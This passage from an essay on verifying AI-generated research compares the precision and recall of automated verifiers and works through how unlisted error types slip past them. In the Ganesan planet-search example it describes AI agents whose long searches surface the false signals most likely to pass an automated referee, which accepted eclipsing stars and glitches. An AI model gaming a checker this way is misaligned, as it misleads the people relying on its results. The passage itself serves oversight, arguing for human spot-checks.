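Recall doesn't count false alarms. A verifier that objected to every sentence would find every error but be useless, and the journal referees who objected to corrected papers were nearly so. *Precision* is the share of a verifier's objections that are right. It is harder to measure than recall because someone has to judge each objection, including those about problems that nobody knew the paper had. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert judge the objections of an earlier model, Codex 5.5, which led on recall when they selected it. We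 can't assume that the newer model, which reached 99% recall, has the same precision.

A harder problem is that any test of recall needs errors that somebody already knows about. The reported results are detection rates under the codebook's classification, with no claim that it covers every error a paper could contain. Suppose a verifier with 99% recall on the benchmark checks 1,000 papers, of which 600 are sound and 400 have one error each, and raises no false alarms. If the codebook covers every error, the verifier misses four, and fewer than 1% of the papers it passes are flawed. If 60 of the errors are of a kind that the codebook omits and the verifier never notices, it misses about 63, and nearly 10% of the papers it passes are flawed, even though its benchmark score is the same.

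Ganesan's planet search shows how this can happen. The final version of its automated referee rejected all 80 fake planets he generated at random. But agents submit the signals that look most like planets after a long search, not random fakes, and earlier versions of the referee accepted eclipsing stars and instrument glitches. He found some of these faults only by examining the accepted claims himself. A laboratory that relies on an automated verifier should likewise have people check a random sample of the papers the verifier passes, since this is the only way to estimate how many errors of an unexpected kind get through.

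### How these checks compare with reruns

The sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts illustrates why the choice of check matters. Checking the published argument line by line shows whether it is valid. Asking the same model to prove the theorem again would not have shown this, whether the model produced a correct proof, a different faulty one or no proof at all.

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
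|---|---|---|
| Fresh rerun on the same data | A conclusion the agent reached partly by luck | Faults in the data, and mistakes the agent makes every time |
| Exact check of a deposited object | Any failure to meet the stated conditions | Wrong conditions, or an outdated record |
| Proof checker | An invalid step | A formal statement that differs from the claim |
| Attempt at refutation with existing data | A rival explanation that someone thinks to test | Explanations nobody considers or the data can't distinguish |
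| Automated verifier with a list of errors | Most errors of the listed kinds | Unlisted kinds of error, and some errors in papers with several |
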